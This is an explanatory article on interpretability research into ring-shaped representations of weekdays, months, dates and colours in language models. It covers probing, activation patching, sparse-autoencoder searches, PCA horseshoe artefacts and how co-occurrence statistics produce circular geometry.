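# Ring-shaped representations in language models and what they show about successor, compositional and deductive tasks

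## What are a ring representation, a successor relation and the three kinds of task?

A ring representation is an arrangement of vectors inside a language model in which the items of a cyclic concept, such as the days of the week or the months of the year, lie around a closed loop in their usual order. Researchers have found such rings in several pretrained models. The finding drew interest because a model could apparently use a ring to count forward through the week by rotating around it. But a model that has a ring can also count by another method or fail to count at all.

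### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) studies Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL. All seven English weekday names are single tokens in these three models, which makes weekdays convenient to study because Monday, for example, takes up only one position in the prompt. The "8B" stands for 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the evidence on rings in pretrained models comes from open models of about that size or smaller, and it may not apply to the largest systems.

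Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any token position the vector is the original plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

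Each layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the answer has to appear after "is", but the information about Monday starts at the "Monday" token, so some head must carry it across. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

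### The researchers' tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. If we collect the vectors at "Monday", "Tuesday" and the other days from many sentences and plot them on the leading components, the days may form a circle.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to read a quantity out of a model's activations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses a "circular probe", which takes the activation at a weekday token and returns two numbers that should match that day's coordinates on an ideal circle.

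Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To apply it to weekdays, researchers run the model on "Two days from Friday is" and save the activation at "Friday" in one layer. They then run it on "Two days from Monday is", but overwrite the activation at "Monday" with the saved one. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the saved activation encoded the day. They repeat this at other layers and positions.

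A researcher can also patch only a few directions of the residual stream, which tests a ring without changing the other directions. A specific causal hypothesis predicts the model's answer after each patch, and the share of patches that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to find where Llama-3.1-8B represents the starting day, the number of steps and the result.

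In patching experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish activations that are *sufficient* to restore a behaviour from activations that are *necessary* to keep it. Neither implies the other. If two attention heads each carry "Monday" to the end of the prompt and either one is enough, disrupting one of them leaves the behaviour unchanged, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the disrupted head plays no part.

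Steering moves an activation to a point the researcher chooses. Gupta and colleagues start from the activation at "Monday", subtract the average Monday vector and add the vector for the desired point on the ring. That point may be Thursday, or a point halfway between Thursday and Friday that perhaps no ordinary sentence produces.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation to see what the model can no longer do. For example, one could replace the ring part of a weekday activation with its average over all seven days and check whether the model can still tell Monday from Friday. Heimersheim and Nanda think using averages is slightly more principled than using zeros, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that either zeros or random noise can push the model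 into states it never reaches on real text. The model may then answer wrongly only because the state is unusual.

### The successor relation on the week

The successor relation, written s, links each item to the next. For the days of the week, it consists of seven pairs: Monday and Tuesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and so on up to Sunday and Monday. Dai (2020) works out its algebra in *Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result*. Applying s twice gives s^2, which links each day to the second day after it, and applying it k times gives s^k.

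Applying s seven times to Monday gives Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday and then Monday again. Every other day also returns to itself after seven steps, so s^7 maps each day to itself. Therefore s^8 equals s, s^9 equals s^2, and in general two powers of s are equal exactly when their exponents differ by a multiple of 7. This leaves only seven different powers, s to s^7.

These seven form a group. Combining any two gives another of the seven (s^5 followed by s^4 is s^9, which is s^2). One of them, s^7, changes nothing. Each can be undone by one of the seven, as s^4 undoes s^3, and how successive steps are grouped doesn't affect the result. If we match each s^k with the remainder when k is divided by 7, combining steps becomes addition modulo 7, which gives the cyclic group Z7. In the same way, months give Z12 and the hours of the day give Z24.

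The alphabet, by contrast, is an open chain, an ordered set with a first and a last item, so Z has no successor. On the alphabet, s^25 contains only the pair (A, Z), and s^26 is empty. No number of forward steps leads from D back to C, whereas on the week six steps forward lead to the same day as one step back. Only a cycle has wrap-around, where counting passes the end and continues from the start, as from Sunday to Monday or December to January.

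Dai concludes that adding a fixed vector can represent the successor in the alphabet but not in a cycle such as the days of the week. Word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, became known for capturing relations as differences, so that one fixed vector leads from each word to its partner. If some vector v led from every day to the next, seven steps would add 7v and return to the starting day. Then 7v would be zero, so v would be zero and all the days would sit at one point. The letters of the alphabet can be kept apart by putting A at 0, B at v, C at 2v, and so on to Z at 25v. For cycles, Dai suggests representing the successor as multiplication by the complex number e^(2πi/k), where k is here the length of the cycle. This rotates a point by 1/k of a full turn.

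The theorem rules out only one format, the fixed difference vector, so it does not prove that a model needs a ring. A model could still place the seven days anywhere and store each day's successor in a lookup table.

### The ideal ring

If we number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), the ideal ring puts day n at the point (cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7), so neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart.

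| Day | n | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

Moving forward k days is a rotation by k × 51.4 degrees. Thursday is at 154.3 degrees, so moving forward five days adds about 257 degrees and gives 411.4. A full turn is 360 degrees, so the point lands at 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. On a number line, the same sum is 3 + 5 = 8, which doesn't correspond to a day until 7 is subtracted. The ring needs no separate subtraction because a full turn of seven days returns to the same point.

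The two coordinates of the ideal ring are a Fourier feature, a pair of directions that encode a number n as the sine and cosine of 2πn/T for some period T. For days of the week, T is 7. The period determines which numbers share a point on the ring. With T = 12, the number 14 shares a point with 2, which suits months because the fourteenth month counting from January is February. With T = 10, it shares a point with 4, which suits decimal arithmetic because the feature gives the last digit. A circle found inside a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its period.

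### Three kinds of task

The first kind is the successor task, naming the item one step after a given one: "The day after Monday is".

The second kind of task is combination, which has two forms. A multi-step task applies the same relation k times to reach the item k steps on, as in "Five days after Thursday is". A two-hop task applies two different relations, f and then g, to reach g(f(x)), as in "The official language of the country where the Colosseum stands is". Here f maps the Colosseum to Italy, and g maps Italy to Italian.

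In the third kind, the deductive task, the model has to derive a conclusion that follows from the premises in the prompt but isn't stated there. An example is "Ann arrived before Ben. Ben arrived before Carla. Did Ann arrive before Carla?"

The abilities these tasks require may not build on one another. A model can do the successor task on weekdays with seven memorised pairs, but for multi-step questions it must either apply those pairs several times within a fixed number of layers or have a shortcut such as rotation or addition. Even then, the skill may work only on some material. Engels and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B every combination of starting month and a step count from 1 to 12, and it answered 143 of 144 correctly. On the corresponding weekday questions, it answered only 29 of 49 correctly. Its accuracy was trivial on bare prompts of the form "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which pose the same sort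 of sum without the days.

Two-hop questions combine two different relations instead of repeating one. A model might encode the facts that the Colosseum is in Italy and that Italians speak Italian, and still fail to combine them. Its layers run in a fixed order, so "Italy" has to be available before the layers that retrieve the language, and in a form those layers can use. The ability to count days doesn't obviously help, because landmarks and countries have no cyclic order.

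In a deductive task, the model has to take the facts from the prompt, because the training data doesn't settle when this particular Ann arrived. It also has to decline to answer when the facts don't settle the question. If Ann and Carla both arrived before Ben, for example, the model can't tell which of the two arrived first. A ring is a poor shape for representing "before". Some number of forward steps leads from any weekday to any other, so "some steps after" is true of every pair and no day comes first. Reasoning about who came before whom requires an open chain. Several tasks could still share a mechanism, but an experiment has to show that they do.

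### Four claims about a ring

People who report a ring may be claiming that the ring is present, that a probe can read it out, that the model uses it, or that it serves several tasks. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Whether a model has a ring depends on the geometry of its activations. To test for a weekday ring, Gupta and colleagues average the activations for each day and check whether the shortest closed tour through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 tours, so an accidental match is unlikely. A model can have a ring and still do no better than guessing at the task. Engels and colleagues found weekday and month rings in GPT-2, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, when guessing would give about 7 and 12.

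A linear probe can easily read a ring from a model's activations, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it can almost always map seven vectors to seven points on a circle, whether in calendar or alphabetical order. Engels and colleagues guard against this overfitting by reducing the activations to their five leading principal components before they train the probe. A probe may also read the wrong information. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, in which the last digits of the two inputs could be decoded but the last digit of their sum was nearly absent.

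To show that a model uses a ring, a researcher has to intervene on it. Engels and colleagues overwrote the ring coordinates at the weekday token in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from another run. This is good evidence that the ring carries which day the prompt names, at least for prompts like theirs, but weaker evidence that the model reaches the answer by moving around the ring. Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition in ordinary base-10 numbers and converts the result afterwards.

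The claim that a ring serves several tasks needs the most evidence. A researcher would have to intervene on the same ring in the same way and see the predicted change in the answers to a successor question, a multi-step question and, say, a deductive puzzle about weekdays. High scores on all three would not be enough, because a generally better model may improve on each for unrelated reasons.

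## Do language models arrange days and months in a ring?

At least the open models that researchers have examined do arrange days and months in a ring. Engels and colleagues found rings of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in 2024 (published at ICLR in 2025), and other groups have since found loops for calendar dates and colours in several more models. Most of the doubt concerns the plots, because common methods for drawing high-dimensional data can bend a straight sequence into something that looks like a ring. Researchers therefore need extra checks to show that December really lies next to January.

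### The search with sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues question the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model represents each concept as one direction and an activation is the sum of a few such directions. A single direction can encode whether a concept is present and how strongly, but a ring needs two directions because one coordinate doesn't separate all the days. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate on the ideal ring.

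Researchers had already found circles in small networks that only do modular arithmetic, but they had seen only hints of them in language models. Adam Yedidia found in 2023 that GPT-2's vectors for token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end, and Rhys Gould and colleagues found features that each respond to all numbers with a particular last digit. Engels and colleagues wanted to find circles for concepts that come from the text itself, using a search that didn't require knowing the concept in advance.

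They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of fixed vectors, called dictionary elements. For each activation, an SAE computes a non-negative number for every element, nearly all of them zero, then multiplies each element by its number and adds up the results. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of elements used. For GPT-2, they used an existing SAE with about 25,000 elements at layer 7. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs on over a billion tokens, one at each of layers 8, 16 and 24, with 65,536 elements each.

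An element can only grow longer or shorter, so it isn't obvious how an SAE would represent a ring. Two elements can span the plane of the ring, but both must then be active at nearly every point, which the penalty discourages. The penalty is lower if the SAE has many elements pointing at different parts of the ring and uses only the nearest few for each point. When Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial points around a circle, an SAE with two elements used both for every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle and used only some of them each time.

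Neighbouring elements on such a circle point in similar directions, so they have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles). Grouping elements by cosine similarity should therefore put the elements of one ring into one cluster. For each cluster, the researchers ran many activations through the SAE, removed the contribution of every element outside the cluster, and applied PCA to the rest.

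They formed 1,000 clusters for GPT-2 and inspected about 500 by eye. Mistral's SAE had too many elements for the same algorithm, so they linked each element to its two most similar neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each group that remained connected as a cluster. This produced about 2,700 clusters, and they inspected about 2,000.

In GPT-2, one cluster showed the weekdays in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century along a curve. Engels and colleagues found the weekdays and months again in Mistral 7B, where tokens such as "winter" also landed between December and January, and a "weekend" group landed between Saturday and Sunday. They found few such shapes among thousands of clusters, and they don't know whether their method missed others, whether they failed to recognise some, or whether there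 aren't many.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, meaning how strongly the cluster was active on a given token. PCA will put intensity first if two occurrences of "Monday" differ more in intensity than Monday differs from Thursday. Stronger activations also lie further from the centre of the ring, so the points form a cone, and the ring appears when we look along its axis.

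Two other results fit this explanation. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", where the wording hardly changes, Engels and colleagues found the ring in the top two components at many, but not all, layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled Mistral's weekday and month vectors to the same length, which removes intensity, and the rings moved to components 1 and 2. The rings also bend up and down along the third component, which a two-dimensional plot hides.

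### Do the two coordinates belong together?

A plot of two components can show two unrelated quantities that merely occur on the same tokens. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues define an *irreducible* feature. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting the axes, then splitting the coordinates into two parts, a and b, can make it either separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise.

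A two-dimensional feature is separable if p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that knowing one coordinate doesn't help predict the other. Latitude and longitude are roughly separable, because they are two separate facts about a place. A ring is not separable, because its coordinates constrain each other. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0.

A feature is a mixture if some of its points lie in fewer dimensions, with b fixed at a single value, and the rest lie elsewhere. For example, a code that gives each breed of dog its own direction is a mixture. A poodle has a nonzero value on the poodle direction and zero on all the others, so only one direction is nonzero at a time and we could describe each one separately.

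Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two-dimensional data, the mutual information between the two coordinates is estimated at 1,000 rotation angles, using a 40 by 40 grid of counts at each angle. S is the lowest of these estimates, so a high S means that no rotation makes the coordinates independent.

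The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. For a direction v and an offset c, a point f lies in the band if |v·f + c| is less than ε times the root-mean-square value of v·f + c over all points. The researchers set ε to 0.1. A low value of the index suggests that the points spread out in two dimensions. On an ideal weekday ring, for instance, such a band can cover at most two of the seven days.

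The researchers scored each GPT-2 cluster by multiplying S by one minus the mixture index, after averaging both indices over several pairs of components. Of the 1,000 clusters, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. These ranks depend on the formula. When the researchers ordered clusters by the worse of their ranks on the two indices, the weekdays came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. The researchers had already picked out all three clusters by eye, so the indices support the finding but didn't produce it.

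A high score also doesn't show that the points form a closed loop. The years of the century ranked above the months on both formulas, even though they have a first and a last member. An open curve such as a horseshoe is about as irreducible as a ring, because its two coordinates constrain each other in much the same way.

### Curves that PCA makes out of any smooth order

Statisticians have known about horseshoes for decades. D. Kendall encountered them in his archaeological work around 1970, and psychologists call them the Guttman effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied them in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls from 2005. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed and used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that distances match the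 measured differences as closely as possible. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

In Diaconis and colleagues' model, the members stand on a straight line from left to right, but the data are reliable only for members who are close together. The model therefore replaces the distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which flattens out as d grows. Two members 0.1 apart get a dissimilarity of 0.095, which is nearly right, while two members a full unit apart get only 0.63. This puts the ends of the line closer together than a straight line allows, so the line bends into a horseshoe, even though nothing about American politics has that shape.

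In an idealised smooth open chain, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the first PCA component is roughly cos(πt), which falls steadily from one end to the other. The second is roughly cos(2πt), which is high at both ends and low in the middle. Since cos(2πt) equals 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which is the horseshoe.

The third component is roughly cos(3πt). Plotting it against the second is even more misleading, because the curve crosses itself and the middle two-thirds of the chain form a closed loop. An analyst searching pairs of components for the roundest plot could easily pick this one and mistake an open chain for a ring.

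Neuroscientists call the same problem "phantom oscillations", a name from a 2023 paper by M. Shinn. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape but start at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case in which every neuron responds with the same bump z(t), scaled by its own factor a and shifted by its own small delay τ. The response is approximately a·z(t) + aτ·z′(t), so a second component appears that follows the slope of the bump. This component goes up and then down like a wave, although nothing in the data oscillates.

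In phantom oscillations, each principal component has its own frequency, and the slower components explain more of the variance, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes in a study of networks that learn nuclear physics. In an ideal ring, two components are the sine and cosine of the same angle, so they share one frequency and explain equal amounts of variance. Comparing the components' frequencies and variances is more informative than checking whether a plot looks round.

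Smoothness could still explain why the weekdays form a ring. If the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are around the week, PCA will produce a circle. That circle wouldn't be an artefact, because Sunday and Monday would be close together in the activations. But PCA can also make an open curve look like a closed loop, so we have to test whether the loop closes in the activations themselves.

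### Testing order and closure

The shortest-tour test that Gupta and colleagues used on weekdays is a good way to check order. It would be stricter for months, because twelve points allow 19,958,400 closed tours, compared with 360 for seven.

But an open chain can also pass this test. The shortest closed tour through a horseshoe visits the items in order and then jumps from the last back to the first. We can test for closure by comparing the length of that jump with the average distance between neighbours, preferably in the full activation space. With seven evenly spaced items, the ratio is 1 on an ideal ring, about 3.9 on a half-circle and 6 on a straight line. We can also run the whole procedure on an open chain, such as seven consecutive letters. If the letters also form a closed loop, the procedure is producing the loops.

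The years of the twentieth century serve as an unplanned control of this kind. Engels and colleagues call the arrangement of these years circular, but the years form an open chain that only looks circular in the plot. Modell and colleagues took the same GPT-2 representations, linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured each point's distance from 1900 along these links. The rank correlation between this distance and the actual year was over 0.99. On a closed ring, the distance would rise until about 1950 and then fall, so the correlation would be poor.

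For calendar dates, there is a more direct test. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, make different shapes compete. For each candidate shape, they write down how far apart any two labels should be. On a line, that is the difference between the dates. On a circle, it is the straight-line distance between two points on the rim, which makes 31 December and 1 January neighbours. They then fit a linear map from the activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances as well as possible, and measure its error on examples that they held back:

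stress = Σ(distance after mapping − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)²

Their prompts describe three people who did something on different dates and then ask, for example, who did it first. In instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the circle fitted the dates better than the line, the half-circle or separate clusters. This is probably the best evidence that the yearly loop closes, because a horseshoe would have fitted the half-circle better. It's also a little surprising, because a model only needs the order from January to December to say who was first within a calendar year. The circle therefore seems to come from what the model has learned about dates rather than from the question.

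Several shapes tended to have similar stress, so Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated cross-validation and 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. The best shape also changed with the question. When the prompt asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct who was born in spring, the dates formed a circle at the date token but clusters at the end of the prompt. Whether we find a ring therefore depends partly on which token we look at.

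Because this method uses the labels, it could force a shape onto the data. Tiblias and colleagues check for this by randomising the labels and fitting again. In one such control, on the lengths of events, they measure fit by −log(stress), where higher is better. The true labels scored between 2.2 and 2.6 in three small models, and the random ones about 0.5.

For weekdays, the result depends on how we shuffle the labels. If we give each sentence a random day, a poor fit shows only that the true activations carry some information about the day. If we instead swap whole days, so that every Monday counts as a Thursday, a linear map can probably still fit the false order, just as a linear probe can. A harder test would be to fit the map on five of the days and predict where the other two fall.

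### Other loops, and the ones a search can miss

Colours also form a loop. Modell and colleagues fed colour names in short sentences to text-embedding-large-3, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. The vectors lay roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange. The researchers had first removed pale and greyish colours, which probably made the loop cleaner because grey is not on the colour wheel. The 365 dates of the year formed a loop in the same model.

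Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the weekday cycle at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the same layer, they found colours on a bowl-shaped surface where hue runs in a circle and lightness adds another dimension. They found these shapes by writing prompts that varied only the day or the colour and then applying PCA, which required knowing the concept in advance. They mainly asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have found the shapes without that knowledge.

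The ideal SAE would represent a ring of weekdays with two or three elements that together span it and are active for every day. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, and none represented the study's curved shapes this way. Each shape was spread across many partly redundant elements, each covering a short stretch. Some elements responded to one particular day. Some year elements responded to a decade and others to a final digit, so they were active once every ten years. The combined output still preserves the geometry, but inspecting elements one at a time won't reveal a ring.

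This also bears on how Engels and colleagues formed their clusters. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant elements for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine elements by concept. Cosine similarity failed, and looking at which elements were active together worked better.

The test was small, and cosine similarity did find weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but it could miss other rings. If seven elements were evenly spaced around an ideal ring, neighbours would have a similarity of 0.62, which is above the 0.5 cut-off for Mistral. If each element also had a large component of its own outside the ring's plane, the similarity could fall below the cut-off and the ring would split into separate clusters.

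Bhalla and colleagues instead use an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For each pair of elements, it estimates whether they are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies and their links to other elements would predict. A strong link, whether positive or negative, counts as evidence that two elements belong to the same shape. The elements for Monday and Friday, for example, get a strong negative link because they almost never respond to the same token. Without a list of concepts to look for, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a previously undescribed one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because many elements respond to several unrelated things, which makes the statistics less clear.

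## Why do rings form, and does forming one require reasoning?

Forming a ring doesn't require reasoning. Writers mention January near February more often than near August, so a method that only records which words appear near each other will arrange the months in a ring. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give the fullest explanation so far in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, and prove it for word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector. These embeddings can't answer questions and have no layers that process a prompt.

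### From word counts to vectors

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur as a nearby pair. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

An entry of zero means two words occur together as often as they would by chance. If they occur together three times that often, the entry is 1. Entries lie between −2 and 2, and those near zero are close to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), the pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association.

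Training word2vec is approximately a search for vectors whose inner products match the entries of M. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The best match in a limited number of dimensions comes from the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by M only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding: a word's coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If we know the eigenvectors, we can therefore work out the shape the months will form.

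### Why equal intervals produce a circle

Suppose the rate at which two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same entry in M as November and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the month table is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the table a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are always sine and cosine waves that fit a whole number of times around the cycle.

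We can check this on the week. Let δ be 51.4 degrees, a seventh of a turn, and give day n the value cos(nδ). Multiplying by a circulant matrix replaces each day's value with a weighted sum of all seven values. The day d steps ahead and the day d steps back have the same weight, and their values add up neatly:

cos((n + d)δ) + cos((n − d)δ) = 2 cos(dδ) cos(nδ)

Every such pair contributes a fixed multiple of day n's value, so the sum is also a fixed multiple of that value. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector. The sine wave is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and plotting one wave against the other gives a circle.

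Suppose now that the similarities between days are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 at distances 0 to 3. Monday's row is then 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6. A wave that fits k times into the week has the eigenvalue

λ_k = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(kδ) + 0.3 cos(2kδ) + 0.2 cos(3kδ)]

For k = 0 this gives 3.2, but that eigenvector has the same value for every day, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average vector (centring). The other six come in pairs:

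| Waves per week (k) | Eigenvalue of each wave | Variance held by the pair | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 66% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 23% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 11% | 0.24 |

After centring, the vector for day n is

w_n = √(2/7) × [√λ_1 cos(nδ), √λ_1 sin(nδ), √λ_2 cos(2nδ), √λ_2 sin(2nδ), √λ_3 cos(3nδ), √λ_3 sin(3nδ)]

The first two coordinates form the weekday ring. The next two also place the days on a circle, but each day is two places after the previous one, so joining the days in calendar order makes a seven-pointed star. Along either the third or fourth axis, the ring rises and falls twice per circuit, giving it a saddle shape. This explains why the rings in Mistral 7B bend up and down along the third component.

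Symmetry alone doesn't put the days in calendar order. If days two apart have a similarity of 0.6, days three apart 0.3 and neighbours 0.2, the matrix is still circulant and has the same eigenvalues as before. But the eigenvalue 1.25 now belongs to the waves that complete three cycles a week, so the largest circle runs Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. The ring follows calendar order only if the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, as it does when similarity falls off smoothly with distance.

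### The match with Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs up to 16 words apart in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They kept only the 25,000 most common words, which left 2.72 billion words of text. The month table was close to circulant, and its entries fell roughly exponentially with the interval between months. The diagonal entries, which pair each month with itself, were the exception, but changing them all by the same amount doesn't change the eigenvectors.

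They computed the word vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of running word2vec. The ring is therefore good evidence that Wikipedia has the required symmetry, but it doesn't test whether training finds the eigenvectors. For that they rely on a 2025 paper by Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese, which showed that word2vec's training approximately finds them.

To test whether the result carries over to a transformer language model, the researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and recorded the activation at the last token. Plots of the predicted curve, the Wikipedia vectors and Gemma's activations look much alike.

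Word embeddings and Gemma differ in how they handle the word "May". A word embedding has to use one vector for both the month and the verb, which pulls May out of place, so the researchers left it out when they computed the principal components for the Wikipedia vectors. Gemma also misplaced May when it received only the bare word, but with the longer prompt the distortion faded over successive layers. Gemma evidently used the context to tell the month from the verb, which a fixed vector can't do.

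The theory also explains why the years of history form an open curve. Years that are close together co-occur more often, but the last year isn't close to the first, so the predicted waves don't complete a whole number of cycles and the curve doesn't close. Wikipedia's curve has small kinks at the two world wars because they have so many articles that those years break the symmetry.

The mathematics is less exact on real text. The simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but Wikipedia's M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. Karkada and colleagues weaken this assumption in an appendix, but the version they use for their plots predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

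### Why the ring survives without month pairs

If the ring depended only on how often months occur near each other, removing that information should destroy it. To remove it, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and left the rest of the matrix alone. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they deleted no sentences. Deleting them would have been a different test, because it would also have changed how often each month occurs with other words.

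With 1,000-dimensional vectors, the months still formed a ring in the correct order (again without May). Their inner products were close to the original entries that the researchers had erased.

The ring survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. An embedding has only 1,000 numbers per word to approximate a table with 25,000 columns, so it can't store every entry separately, but it can approximate many entries at once by giving seasonal words a position in the year. If December and January are both placed close to "ski", they end up close to each other, even though the table shows no special connection between them.

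Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many words. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their peaks, so the table for all seasonal words is circulant. Its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of these words. Erasing the month pairs changes only 144 entries (12 × 12), however many seasonal words there are. With enough of them, the change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors.

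The researchers tested this by keeping only the twelve months and a few helper words, with the month pairs still erased. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the ring, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" left the months out of order. The researchers gave the method some help by picking the seasonal words for their similarity to the months and using the calendar order to score them. But the error also fell, though more slowly, as they added words chosen at random from the vocabulary, which suggests that seasonal information is spread widely across the language.

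### Rings that come from compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a month ring in a different kind of network. They were studying superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share directions, so activating one partly activates others. Prieto and colleagues show that this interference, which earlier work had mostly treated as noise, can help when the features tend to occur together.

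Their network is an autoencoder, which is trained to compress its input into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each input records which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but not their order. When the middle layer had 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards December, so having "December" in a passage helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When all the months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

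Prieto and colleagues also applied PCA to the twelve month columns of the input data and found the same circle there, without training a network.

The ring in the autoencoder depends on how much the network has to compress its input. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the month vectors moved towards right angles to one another and the ring disappeared, while the Roman numerals from I to X kept their order for longer. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, so with enough dimensions it can give each month its own direction. Adding dimensions to a word embedding doesn't remove its ring, because the embedding has to match the similarities between words.

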